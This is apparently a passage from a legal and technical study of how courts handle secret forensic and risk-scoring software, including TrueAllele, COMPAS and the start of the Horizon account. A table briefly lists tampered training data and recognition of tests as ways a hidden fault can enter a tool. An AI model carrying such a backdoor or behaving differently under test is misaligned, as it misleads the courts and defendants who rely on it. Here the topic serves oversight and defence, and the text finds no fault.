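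A better option is a model whose weights the laboratory can download and keep. The laboratory can then record the file's cryptographic hash, validate that exact model and rerun a case years later for an appeal. A saved model also keeps its faults, so the laboratory would have to follow reports of new problems, as STRmix's users do, and move new cases to a corrected version while preserving the old one. If the laboratory must use a vendor's online service, it needs a contract that requires the vendor to name the exact version used in each case and keep that version available until the appeals are over.

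## Getting access to the code and the model

If a laboratory keeps the exact program that produced a result, someone can examine it later, but the opposing side still needs permission. The program often belongs to a company that is not a party to the case. Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, does not give TrueAllele's source code even to the laboratories that license the software.

Abebe and colleagues describe several legal routes that the defense in an American criminal case can try. One is discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Prosecutors must share certain material from their own files and from the people who worked on the investigation, but they can't share code they have never had. They also have a constitutional duty, called the Brady duty, to disclose evidence that favors the defendant. This duty might cover a fault that the police laboratory knew about, but not one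 that nobody on the prosecution's side has discovered.

The defense can also serve a subpoena on the company itself, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. The company may ask a judge to cancel it. Finally, the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, mainly by cross-examining them at trial. Parties to a civil case can use discovery and subpoenas but not the other two routes.

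### *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*

In 1977, police in Long Beach, California, found a 17-year-old dead in her apartment with an electrical wire around her neck. In 2012, a laboratory matched DNA from the case to Martell Chubbs and estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have the same profile. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion (billion billion) times more probable than a coincidental match to an unrelated Black person.

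Chubbs's lawyer said the DNA was the only evidence against him and asked for the source code to find out how the program had reached such a different figure. The trial judge ordered Cybergenetics's founder, Mark Perlin, to produce it. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecutors would not hand it over, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal reversed that order. It held that a defendant who wants a trade secret must first make a "particularized showing" that the secret is relevant and necessary to the defense. Chubbs's expert had said that only the code would allow a full check of the analysis, but he had not said how he would use it. The court added that Chubbs's lawyer had patents, articles and manuals describing TrueAllele, and that her evident understanding of the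 method weakened her claim to need the code.

The court was right that the request was vague. But in its second reason, it confused the method, which articles and manuals describe, with the tool. The two can differ, as they did in New York, where the manual for FST was wrong about what the program did.

In 2018, a California appeals court also told a trial judge to deny a defendant's request for the STRmix program, its code and the developer's internal validation studies, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

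Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months. In a later talk, Cybergenetics (2022) listed the results of other programs on the same data. All of them favored the conclusion that he had contributed, with ratios from about 5 billion to 1.2 quintillion. A fault peculiar to TrueAllele is therefore unlikely to have implicated him. But two versions of one program, LikeLTD, differed by a factor of about 1,700, which supports the lawyer's view that a general description of a method does not explain a particular number.

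### *State v. Pickett*

One night in April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Officers found a revolver and a ski mask along the route one of the men, Corey Pickett, took as he fled. TrueAllele linked his DNA to both. Perlin testified for two days at a Frye hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for TrueAllele's source code, bug reports, change logs and test records.

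Cybergenetics offered an inspection, but the two sides could not agree on the terms. The expert would have to work under supervision and take only handwritten notes. Any breach would bring automatic liability of $1 million, and the defense would need $3 million of insurance. Perlin estimated that reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take one person about eight and a half years.

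The appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) lists what a judge should consider before granting such a request:

1. whether there is a rational basis for it, including support from expert testimony;
2. how specific it is;
3. how the judge could protect the company's intellectual property;
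4. anything else particular to the case.

The judges used Perlin's estimate against him, reasoning that if reading the code would take more than eight years, an expert with a pen and no way to run it could not examine it properly. They also pointed out that a federal court in California that handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes has a model protective order that sets no automatic fine and lets experts print parts of the code.

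*Pickett* and *Chubbs* apply similar tests, since both require the defense to show a particularized need, but the defense in *Pickett* had much better evidence. Nathaniel Adams, who had found FST's undisclosed function, submitted a 24-page declaration explaining what he would examine in TrueAllele and why. Chubbs's lawyer could not have used the FST example, because no court had yet ordered New York's laboratory to release FST's code when the California court ruled in *Chubbs* in January 2015.

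The New Jersey judges also declined to follow 18 earlier rulings against disclosure. The first appeals court to consider the question, in Pennsylvania in 2012, had relied on two validation studies without mentioning that Perlin had co-written both. Later courts cited that decision, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

However, they overstated some of their evidence. They wrote that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt, but the later tests support this only weakly. They also said that analysts had found STRmix's faults after a court forced its owners to reveal the code, but conceded later in the opinion that testing had already revealed them. Even so, the FST example alone makes a request for code reasonable.

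### *State v. Chun*

New Jersey's judges had already seen the value of a code review in *State v. Chun*, in which twenty people accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine. A retired judge heard four months of testimony and found the machine reliable, subject to some changes. In 2007, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back so that the defendants could have the code analyzed at their own expense (*State v. Chun*, 2007).

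The analysis revealed a hidden programming error that could make the final blood alcohol figure wrong when the machine took three breath samples. The machine normally takes two, and takes a third only if the first two results are too far apart. The reviewers also found that the machine's ability to detect a catastrophic error and shut down was switched off.

Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, wrote for the court that an exhaustive review had found few actual errors. The court admitted Alcotest results on the condition that the state correct the error and switch the shutdown feature back on. The state also had to lock the software so that only the manufacturer could change it, print the version number on every report and announce future revisions.

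Because the reviewers knew exactly what triggered the error, the court could limit its remedy to the affected results. The machine printed the separate measurements correctly even when the final figure was wrong, so the state could recalculate every three-sample result. Judges who doubted firearms examiners could not isolate the errors this way, and could only soften the wording of every identification.

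Someone still has to enforce such conditions. Five years later, lawyers for the drivers complained that the state had not made the required software changes. The court upheld the machine again, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

### Confronting a program

The right to confront witnesses applies to "testimonial" statements, roughly those made to provide evidence for a prosecution. If a program's output is such a statement, the defense may be entitled to question whoever made the statement, but it is not obvious who that is.

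In *People v. Wakefield*, a New York appeals court held in 2019 that a TrueAllele report was testimonial but that the source code was not the "declarant", the one making the statement. It added that an "artificial intelligence-type system" might be a declarant in a future case (New York Appellate Digest, 2019). The state's highest court then upheld the use of the evidence in *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022). It held that the defense had no right to the code, either for the Frye hearing or to confront the witnesses (New York Appellate Digest, 2022).

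According to Cen and colleagues, the majority reasoned that cross-examining Perlin was enough because analysts set the program's parameters and reviewed its results. Judge Rivera agreed with the outcome but not with this reasoning, and pointed out that Perlin had testified, "TrueAllele does the work, we don't". She suggested that judges could use protective orders to give the defense access in future cases.

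Rivera's objection is a good one. Another problem is that cross-examination can bring out only what a witness knows. Perlin could have explained TrueAllele's design at length, but he could not have described a fault he didn't know about.

The right to confrontation has also been a weak basis for obtaining the code in other cases. In *Chubbs*, the court held that this right applies at trial and does not entitle the defense to privileged material before trial. In *Chun*, the court decided that a breath tester's report is not testimonial, but still required the state to produce documents about the machine and let the defense question its operator.

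### Twenty-one refusals in 24 cases

Decisions like *Pickett* are rare. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the defense had contested access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them:

| Test for admitting the evidence | Refused | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Frye, in state courts | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's test, similar to Frye | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's mixed test | 2 | 1 |
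| Daubert, in state courts | 3 | 0 |
| Daubert, in federal court | 0 | 1 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of test makes little difference. In *State v. Simmer*, for example, Nebraska's highest court applied *Daubert* but did not require independent testing of the code. Their conclusion may be right, but four *Daubert* cases are too few to establish it. Many of the courts behind the 21 refusals also relied on one another, so the refusals are not independent. The survey covers only one product, and courts in other cases have ordered access to the code for FST and STRmix.

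The three orders in *Pickett*, *Ellis* and *Watson* are among the more recent decisions. In each case, the defense argued that independent reviewers had found errors in similar software that other methods had missed. This argument helped the defense escape what Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22. A court will not order disclosure until the defense explains why it needs the code, and the defense often can't explain this without seeing the code. Cen and colleagues call the wider problem the "privatization of proof", in which a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that the defense could give only after seeing that evidence.

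The California court wanted to know what the code might reveal that would help Chubbs. That question is especially hard for a defendant facing a hidden condition. Someone who suspects a particular fault can answer it, but nobody can describe a condition they do not know exists. Citing an example from another program partly solves the problem, but only if an earlier judge granted access without such an example.

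### Trade secrets and protective orders

Developers have serious reasons for refusing. In his declaration in *Chubbs*, Perlin said that Cybergenetics had invested millions of dollars over 20 years, and that a competitor with the code could easily copy the program, which cost laboratories at least $60,000 at the time. He argued that reading the code would not yield meaningful information and that validation studies were the proper test. TrueAllele had more than 30 of these studies by the time of *Pickett*. Perlin also offered to run extra tests on data from the defense and to show defense experts how the system worked.

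Rebecca Wexler, a law professor and one of Abebe's co-authors, has argued that courts don't need a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because a protective order can protect the owner. Trade secret law is meant to stop competitors from stealing a company's work, and a defendant is not a competitor. Companies suing each other routinely examine each other's code under such orders. California law lets a judge in a criminal case vet the defense's expert and reject one with competing economic interests.

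Wexler's argument is stronger. Judges accept the risk of a leak in business disputes where much more money is at stake, and they can punish anyone who breaks an order. A company that finds any risk unacceptable can keep its secret if the prosecution does not use the evidence. The trial judge in *Chubbs* took that approach. So did a federal judge in Houston in 2017, in a lawsuit over a secret formula for rating teachers. He thought the right remedy was to stop the school district from using the scores, not to make the owner publish the formula.

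The argument about validation is stronger, because reading code can't establish a program's error rate. But the studies of TrueAllele are a weak substitute for an outside examination. People from Cybergenetics or law enforcement took part in 35 of the 36 studies in *Pickett*, and the version used in that case was newer than any version studied.

Protective orders can harm other defendants by keeping the code from them, as the one in the FST case did for more than a year. If an expert finds a hidden condition, everyone whose evidence met that condition should hear about it. A judge could keep the code confidential but let the expert disclose what triggers the fault and how it changes the result.

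### Exchanging one kind of access for another

An opponent might examine more than the source code. Cen and colleagues list seven areas in which a company usually has an advantage: the model, its data, its documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. They argue that one kind of access can often replace another. An expert who can't see the code might learn as much from detailed documents and enough computing power to run many tests.

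A proposed test for judges deciding requests for access has three steps. The judge first asks whether the requester could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. If either is true, the request fails.

In the second step, the judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would allow the requester to reproduce the basis of the claim. In a hiring discrimination case, this might mean running the screening software on a sample of applications to see whether it disadvantages one group. The request passes if

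requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk

The benefit is roughly what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. The risk is the harm disclosure could do to the company, adjusted for its likelihood. In the third step, the company may offer a substitute if it is just as useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

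Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline in a DNA case is running the program on the evidence, which has a benefit of 60 and a risk of 10. The defense wants the source code, which has a benefit of 300 and a risk of 100. The benefit-to-risk ratio is 6 for the baseline and 3 for the code, so the request fails, even though the code's benefit is five times as large. If a protective order reduced the code's risk to 25, its ratio would rise to 12 and the request would pass.

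The test usefully pushes both sides to discuss alternatives instead of arguing only about the code. But judges would have little basis for choosing the numbers. The first step could also bring back the Catch-22. If a program has no hidden condition, even full access would not prove that it has one, so a judge who doesn't know whether it does can't decide whether the request should proceed. The test would work better for forensic tools if the defense had to show only that access would help reveal whether the program works on the evidence in the case.

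The Houston case also shows that code may be useless without data. The teachers' expert had access to far more of the code than an ordinary teacher, but could not reproduce any of the scores, because each one depended on the results of teachers and students across the state.

### What to ask for

The most useful kind of access depends on how a hidden condition got into the tool:

| Origin of the condition | Most useful access | What could still go wrong |
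|---|---|---|
| Undocumented branch | Source code, change log and a working copy | The expert may not realize that the branch matters |
| Thin or skewed training data | The data, or a count of each type of example | Nobody may think of the missing type |
| Accidental association | A working copy for rerunning the evidence with changes, and the model weights | The expert may change the wrong features |
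| Deliberate design | Source code, internal messages and employees' sworn testimony | The people who hid it may lie |
| Tampered training data | Weights, training data and records of who supplied them | Some tampering is undetectable |
| Recognition of tests | Logs of real use, to compare with the tests | The right answers in real cases are unknown |

Most of these disputes are about source code, which is the best answer to the first problem and partly answers the fourth. The order in *Pickett* covered source code and development documents. A lawyer challenging a neural network should also ask for the weights and training data by name, especially since *Pickett* makes the specificity of the request one of the considerations.

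A working copy of the program is often the best thing to request first. It reveals little about how the program is written, and an expert could have used such a copy to discover that FST was ignoring a location. Cybergenetics lets people test TrueAllele online, according to Perlin's declaration in *Pickett*. It is better for the defense to run the tests than for the company to run them, because the defense can keep its strategy private.

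### Recent rulings and a proposed law

Cen and colleagues review several 2025 rulings on access in civil lawsuits over AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant asked for the data Workday had used to check its screening tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The court accepted this, although Workday's fact sheet described statistical tests for bias. When a judge lets a company's choice of words settle the matter, other companies have a reason not to test their tools.

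Other requesters obtained more. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in May 2025 to keep records of its models' answers that it would otherwise have deleted. In December, the court ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with users' identities removed. In a case about an algorithm that allegedly led UnitedHealth to deny care, a judge refused in September 2025 to limit the first stage of discovery to the individual patients who had sued. The plaintiffs in that case obtained most of what they wanted, but not the source code or the underlying data.

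Logs are useful only if someone has kept them. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a couple challenged a visa refusal in which an officer had used software to organize their application. The immigration department deleted the software's spreadsheets every day. The judge said this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the department to stop.

U.S. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024. It would have abolished the trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases, entitled defendants to the source code and a working copy of the program, and directed NIST to set testing standards. None of the versions became law, and the ban on the privilege would not have bound state courts, which heard 23 of the 24 disputes over TrueAllele's code.

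## Risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions

Judges and parole boards use software to predict whether people will commit new crimes. These predictions influence who waits for trial in jail, who gets probation and who leaves prison early. They usually do so without the kind of reliability hearing that a defendant can request for forensic software at trial.

### What a risk score is

There are hundreds of risk-assessment tools. A typical one gives points to facts about a person, such as age, past arrests and employment, then adds up the points. The number of points for each fact depends on how closely that fact correlated with new arrests in past data.

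COMPAS, sold by the company equivant (formerly Northpointe), is one of the best-known risk assessment tools. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to give separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent one. Most of the 137 inputs that critics often cite identify needs, such as help with addiction, and do not affect the risk scores, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

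A COMPAS score shows how the raw score the program calculates for a person ranks against the scores of a reference group. Suppose, using invented figures, that a man's raw score is higher than 65% of one reference group and 85% of another. He would get a 7 with the first group and a 9 with the second, from the same answers and the same formula. The choice of group is therefore a setting that changes the result, and it is a hidden condition if the judge doesn't know about it.

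### Why Rule 702 seldom applies

Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts bail, sentencing and probation decisions from nearly all the other rules, including Rule 702. Many states have similar exemptions. Parole boards are not courts and generally don't follow trial rules of evidence. These exemptions make sense because a sentencing judge needs to know a lot about a person, and trial rules would exclude much of that information, such as letters from relatives.

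Federal sentencing guidelines still require information to have "sufficient indicia of reliability", a much looser standard than Rule 702. Privilege rules continue to apply, so a company may be able to keep its formula secret in a hearing where the defendant can't use Rule 702 to demand proof that it works.

### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report cautioned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years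 in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and courts had already held that a judge may not rely on a report the defendant had no chance to answer. Loomis said the formula's secrecy put him in the same position.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's argument that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS risk scores. Loomis could check a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 arrests. He also saw the same scores as the judge and could argue that other information showed they were wrong. The court added that some other states had studied COMPAS and found it accurate enough.

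Seeing the inputs and the scores lets a defendant catch a wrong answer, but it can't reveal what the program does with a right one. Imagine that COMPAS simply multiplied each of those 21 answers by a weight and added up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₁x₂₁

Loomis knew the answers and roughly knew the total, which gave him one equation with 21 unknown weights. Countless formulas, with and without a hidden condition, would fit his report equally well. He could have learned much more by changing one answer at a time and rerunning the program, but he had no copy of it. Cen and colleagues add that one can't tell from one person's inputs and scores whether a result reflects that person's circumstances, a group effect or an unsuitable reference population.

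Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that the program assessed both sexes in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court never established who was right, but allowed the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, and she called the court's refusal a mistake.

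Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. The court did not consider this argument because Wisconsin's evidence rules don't apply at sentencing. It also said that it was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the research on COMPAS, a task that *Daubert* assigns to trial judges.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that:

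- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
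- the tool was meant for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

None of these warnings could reveal a hidden condition. Because they appear in every report, they can't help a judge tell an affected result from a sound one, just as the softened wording of firearms testimony can't. The fourth warning is the most useful because it identifies a specific test that somebody could run.

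The court also relied on people to notice bad scores. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Staff may catch a score that looks odd, but a hidden condition that turned a 5 into a 7 would produce a score that looks ordinary.

Requiring independent reasons is a better safeguard because it limits the harm from a wrong score, whatever the cause. But it is hard to enforce. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this claim, which nobody could have tested.

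### *Ewert v. Canada*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew that nobody had validated COMPAS on the state's population, and it required a warning. Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada required research in a case involving a similar lack of validation.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. The prison service used five tools to assess whether prisoners were psychopaths or likely to reoffend. The tools' developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert's results influenced his security level, his requests for escorted leave and the service's recommendations on parole.

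Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools were probably less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but could not say whether the effect was trivial or serious. An appeals court ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) that he didn't have to show this, because the law required the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to make sure its information was as accurate as possible. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these tools, although it had studied others and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

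The government's lawyers argued that a statistical score can predict well or badly but can't be accurate or inaccurate. The court replied that people value such tools because researchers can validate them, which is all the more reason to validate them.

*Ewert v. Canada* offers a more promising approach to hidden conditions than *Loomis*. Ewert needed only a credible reason to doubt the tools and proof that the Correctional Service of Canada had not looked into it. A challenger who can see neither the formula nor the data could meet that standard if the developers had tested the tool on too few people from a particular group, but the standard would not help with a condition that nobody suspects.

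Ewert's victory was also limited. The court rejected his constitutional claims, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners. It said the prison service could keep using the tools only if it researched them. Two of the nine judges thought the law required only accurate record-keeping. The decision rests on a Canadian statute about prisons, and Rule 702 imposes no similar duty on agencies that use a tool.

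### The Houston teachers' case

An employment dispute in Houston led to a stronger ruling against secrecy than Loomis's challenge to his prison sentence. From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on their students' progress in standardized tests. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a secret program. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

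SAS divided each teacher's score by its margin of statistical error, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest category, "well below" average. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between a teacher at −2.01, who fell in that category, and one at −1.99, who did not. The district never checked the scores. It also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might change other teachers' results.

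In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered the scoring method separately from whether the software applied it correctly. The teachers argued that test scores were an irrational way to measure teaching. Judge Stephen Smith rejected that claim because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". But he let the teachers pursue a due process claim that they could not check whether the program had calculated their scores correctly. For this claim, "accuracy" meant only that properly working software had applied the method of its developer, SAS, to the right data.

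Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court ruled in their favor because the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples and they could not have them retested, even though they knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director. By the same reasoning, a general description of SAS's program was not enough.

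Smith did not make a final ruling on the claim. The district settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). It agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

The usual way to reconcile this case with *Loomis* is to say that Houston's scores could decide whether a teacher kept a job, while a COMPAS score was one factor among several. That difference is real, but relying on it means trusting judges and officials about how much a score influenced them. Houston's district also said its scores were only one factor, and Smith didn't believe it. His approach is better suited to hidden conditions, because a person who can recalculate a score from the documented method can discover that the program does something else.

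### How COMPAS appears to use age

Researchers have tried to do this for COMPAS without seeing the program. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the raw score for violent crime as a sum:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights are secret, but Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found a way to test the formula without them. At any given age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has no points for the last three items. For such people, age and age at first arrest are the same, so each extra year should lower the score by w₁ + w₂. On a graph of score against age, the lowest scores should form a straight line.

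The researchers plotted the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against age, and the lowest scores formed a curve. This test works only if the data include, at most ages, someone with the lowest possible score for that age. The researchers could largely check this condition for criminal history, but not for questions about work and education. They accept that only COMPAS's designers can confirm the result.

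Northpointe representatives Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied that the guide was a "clearly informal description", and that explaining how the program transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker object that the guide contains an equation, which readers will naturally take literally. They see the reply as a sign that they were right about the curve.

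They probably were, but a curve may well be more accurate than a straight line, as it would be if the risk of a new crime falls faster between ages 20 and 30 than between 50 and 60. The problem is that anyone relying on the guide would misunderstand the program, as analysts in New York did when they read in FST's manual that the software used every location.

Stevenson and Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the COMPAS violent-crime score to age. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). Rudin and colleagues dispute Stevenson and Slobogin's method, which could not account for answers missing from the data, but agree that COMPAS depends heavily on age. A judge who considers youth a reason for leniency may not realize that it raises the defendant's risk score.

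Northpointe also said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. If so, Wisconsin's corrections department could have settled how COMPAS used gender, but the court in *Loomis* heard only two competing accounts. An agency's access doesn't protect a defendant if nobody in the courtroom has the information. By 2020, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which Rudin and colleagues welcomed as a big change.

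### Wrong answers and coding errors

Glenn Rodríguez's experience casts doubt on the court's assumption in *Loomis* that defendants could protect themselves by correcting their answers. New York's parole board turned him down in 2016, after COMPAS had rated him high risk despite an almost spotless prison record. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* attributes the denial to an error. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his questionnaire but could not show how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret. Wexler, the critic of trade secret privilege, publicized his story. The board released him the following year.

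Secrecy makes both hidden conditions and ordinary mistakes harder to prove. In the Broward County data, Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal records and low scores. They could not tell whether the low scores were correct or came from typing errors or faults in the calculation. They also report that the county had used a score designed for parole to decide whether to release people before trial. Using the wrong score can mislead a judge even if the program works as its designers intended.

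The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, is more open. Congress ordered its creation in the First Step Act of 2018, and a prisoner's risk category helps determine whether credits earned in prison programs can lead to early release. The points for each answer are public, and the Act requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year. Publishing the points did not prevent errors in how the department coded and scored the tool. A required review found them in 2021, and the department issued a corrected version.

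A model can be simple enough for anyone to check. Rudin and colleagues give an example, which they don't recommend using, that predicts a new arrest for three groups:

- men aged 19 or 20;
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three past offenses;
- anyone with more than three past offenses.

Under this rule, the prediction for a man with no record changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday. That is strange, but his lawyer can see it and object.

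### The dispute over race

Most public debate about COMPAS has been about race. In 2016, ProPublica analyzed the Broward County scores and reported that COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* attributes the finding to faulty statistics. Part of the disagreement is about what fairness means, since several reasonable definitions can't all be met at once. Rudin and her co-authors also think ProPublica assumed the wrong relationship between age and score. Scholars are still working out how such definitions of fairness relate to constitutional law, which is the subject of *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

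An average difference between groups may be unjust, but it isn't itself a hidden condition, because a completely public formula can produce such a difference. Rudin and colleagues show that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

### Why outcomes give little feedback

Many of a risk tool's wrong predictions can never expose a hidden condition in the tool. When a judge holds someone in jail because of a high score, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

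Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people as high risk. Judges hold 800 and release 200, and police arrest 100 of the 200 for new crimes. The tool appears to be right half the time. But the true figure could be as low as 10% (100 in 1,000) if none of the 800 would have been arrested if released, or as high as 90% (900 in 1,000) if all of them would have been. It is presumably in between, but is unlikely to be exactly 50%, because judges probably released the people who seemed safest.

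The missing outcomes also make scores that are too high harder to detect than scores that are too low. If a hidden condition gives dangerous people low scores, judges will release some of them, and their new crimes will attract attention. Rudin and her co-authors mention a person who committed a murder while on bail, after a data error in another tool had led to the release. If a condition instead gives harmless people high scores, judges will hold more of them, and no one will see that they would have committed no crime if released. A developer who fixes only the errors that people notice will gradually make a tool harsher.

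Researchers can partly get around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, since the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would have held. This can help them estimate the average error rate more accurately, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare condition that changes how the tool behaves. People sentenced to prison are usually released eventually, but by then they are older and prison may have changed them.

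Even for people who are released, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a score was accurate. If a tool gives someone a 30% chance of a new arrest and no arrest follows, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. Testers also cannot create defendants whose futures are already known, the way a DNA laboratory can create test mixtures. They can still rerun the tool with small changes to a person's answers, because that requires no outcome data.

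Feedback is better when a tool predicts behavior in custody, because staff can see how the people they hold behave. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a New Mexico jail, discusses using COMPAS to identify people likely to break the jail's rules. The study recommends continual revalidation because jails and their populations change. The jail's previous validation was in 2020, apparently by the same Jackson and Mendoza who had defended COMPAS for Northpointe.

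## Rules written for machine evidence in England and the United States

Wisconsin prosecutors did not have to prove that COMPAS worked before a judge used it to sentence Eric Loomis. When computer records are offered at trial, English courts similarly presume that the computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't, and this presumption helped to convict hundreds of innocent people. In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers has drafted a rule that would instead require the party offering an AI system's output to prove that it is reliable. The draft has stalled, and even if it took effect, many tools with hidden conditions would still meet its standard.

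### From section 69 to a presumption

England once put the burden on the proponent too. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone offering computer-generated evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. This requirement could be easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective could satisfy it by testifying that the shop's tills had been working normally. Such a witness would notice a broken till but not one that mishandled a rare type of transaction.

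In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended returning to an older presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Commission made clear that this presumption covered computers, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). Parliament repealed section 69 in a 1999 act, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

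An opponent can rebut the presumption. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence* explains that once there is evidence of a computer not working properly, the party relying on it has to satisfy the court that it was working properly. This rule suits machines with obvious faults, such as a stopped clock, but if the fault is a hidden condition, the opponent needs evidence of it to start the inquiry that might reveal it. Defendants who ask for source code face the same problem.

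### Horizon and the Post Office prosecutions

From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall in their accounts. Mason (2025) told the Ministry of Justice in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it charged many sub-postmasters with theft, fraud or false accounting.

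Horizon's faults appeared only in particular circumstances. One came to light in 2015 in the Scottish village of Dalmellington. When a sub-postmaster was transferring £8,000 in cash to another branch, the screen did not respond as expected, and each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded four transfers totaling £32,000, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found that the same fault had occurred 112 times in 88 branches over about five years. The Post Office had more than 11,000 branches, so over 99% were unaffected. Another fault, in 2010, affected about 60 branches and occurred only if a clerk canceled at a certain point while closing the accounts.

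These small shares are misleading, because the Post Office did not choose branches to prosecute at random. It investigated the ones where Horizon showed a shortfall. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 10,000 branches, and that in one year 20 of them have a real theft and another 20 have a false shortfall. Horizon is right about

9,980 ÷ 10,000 = 99.8%

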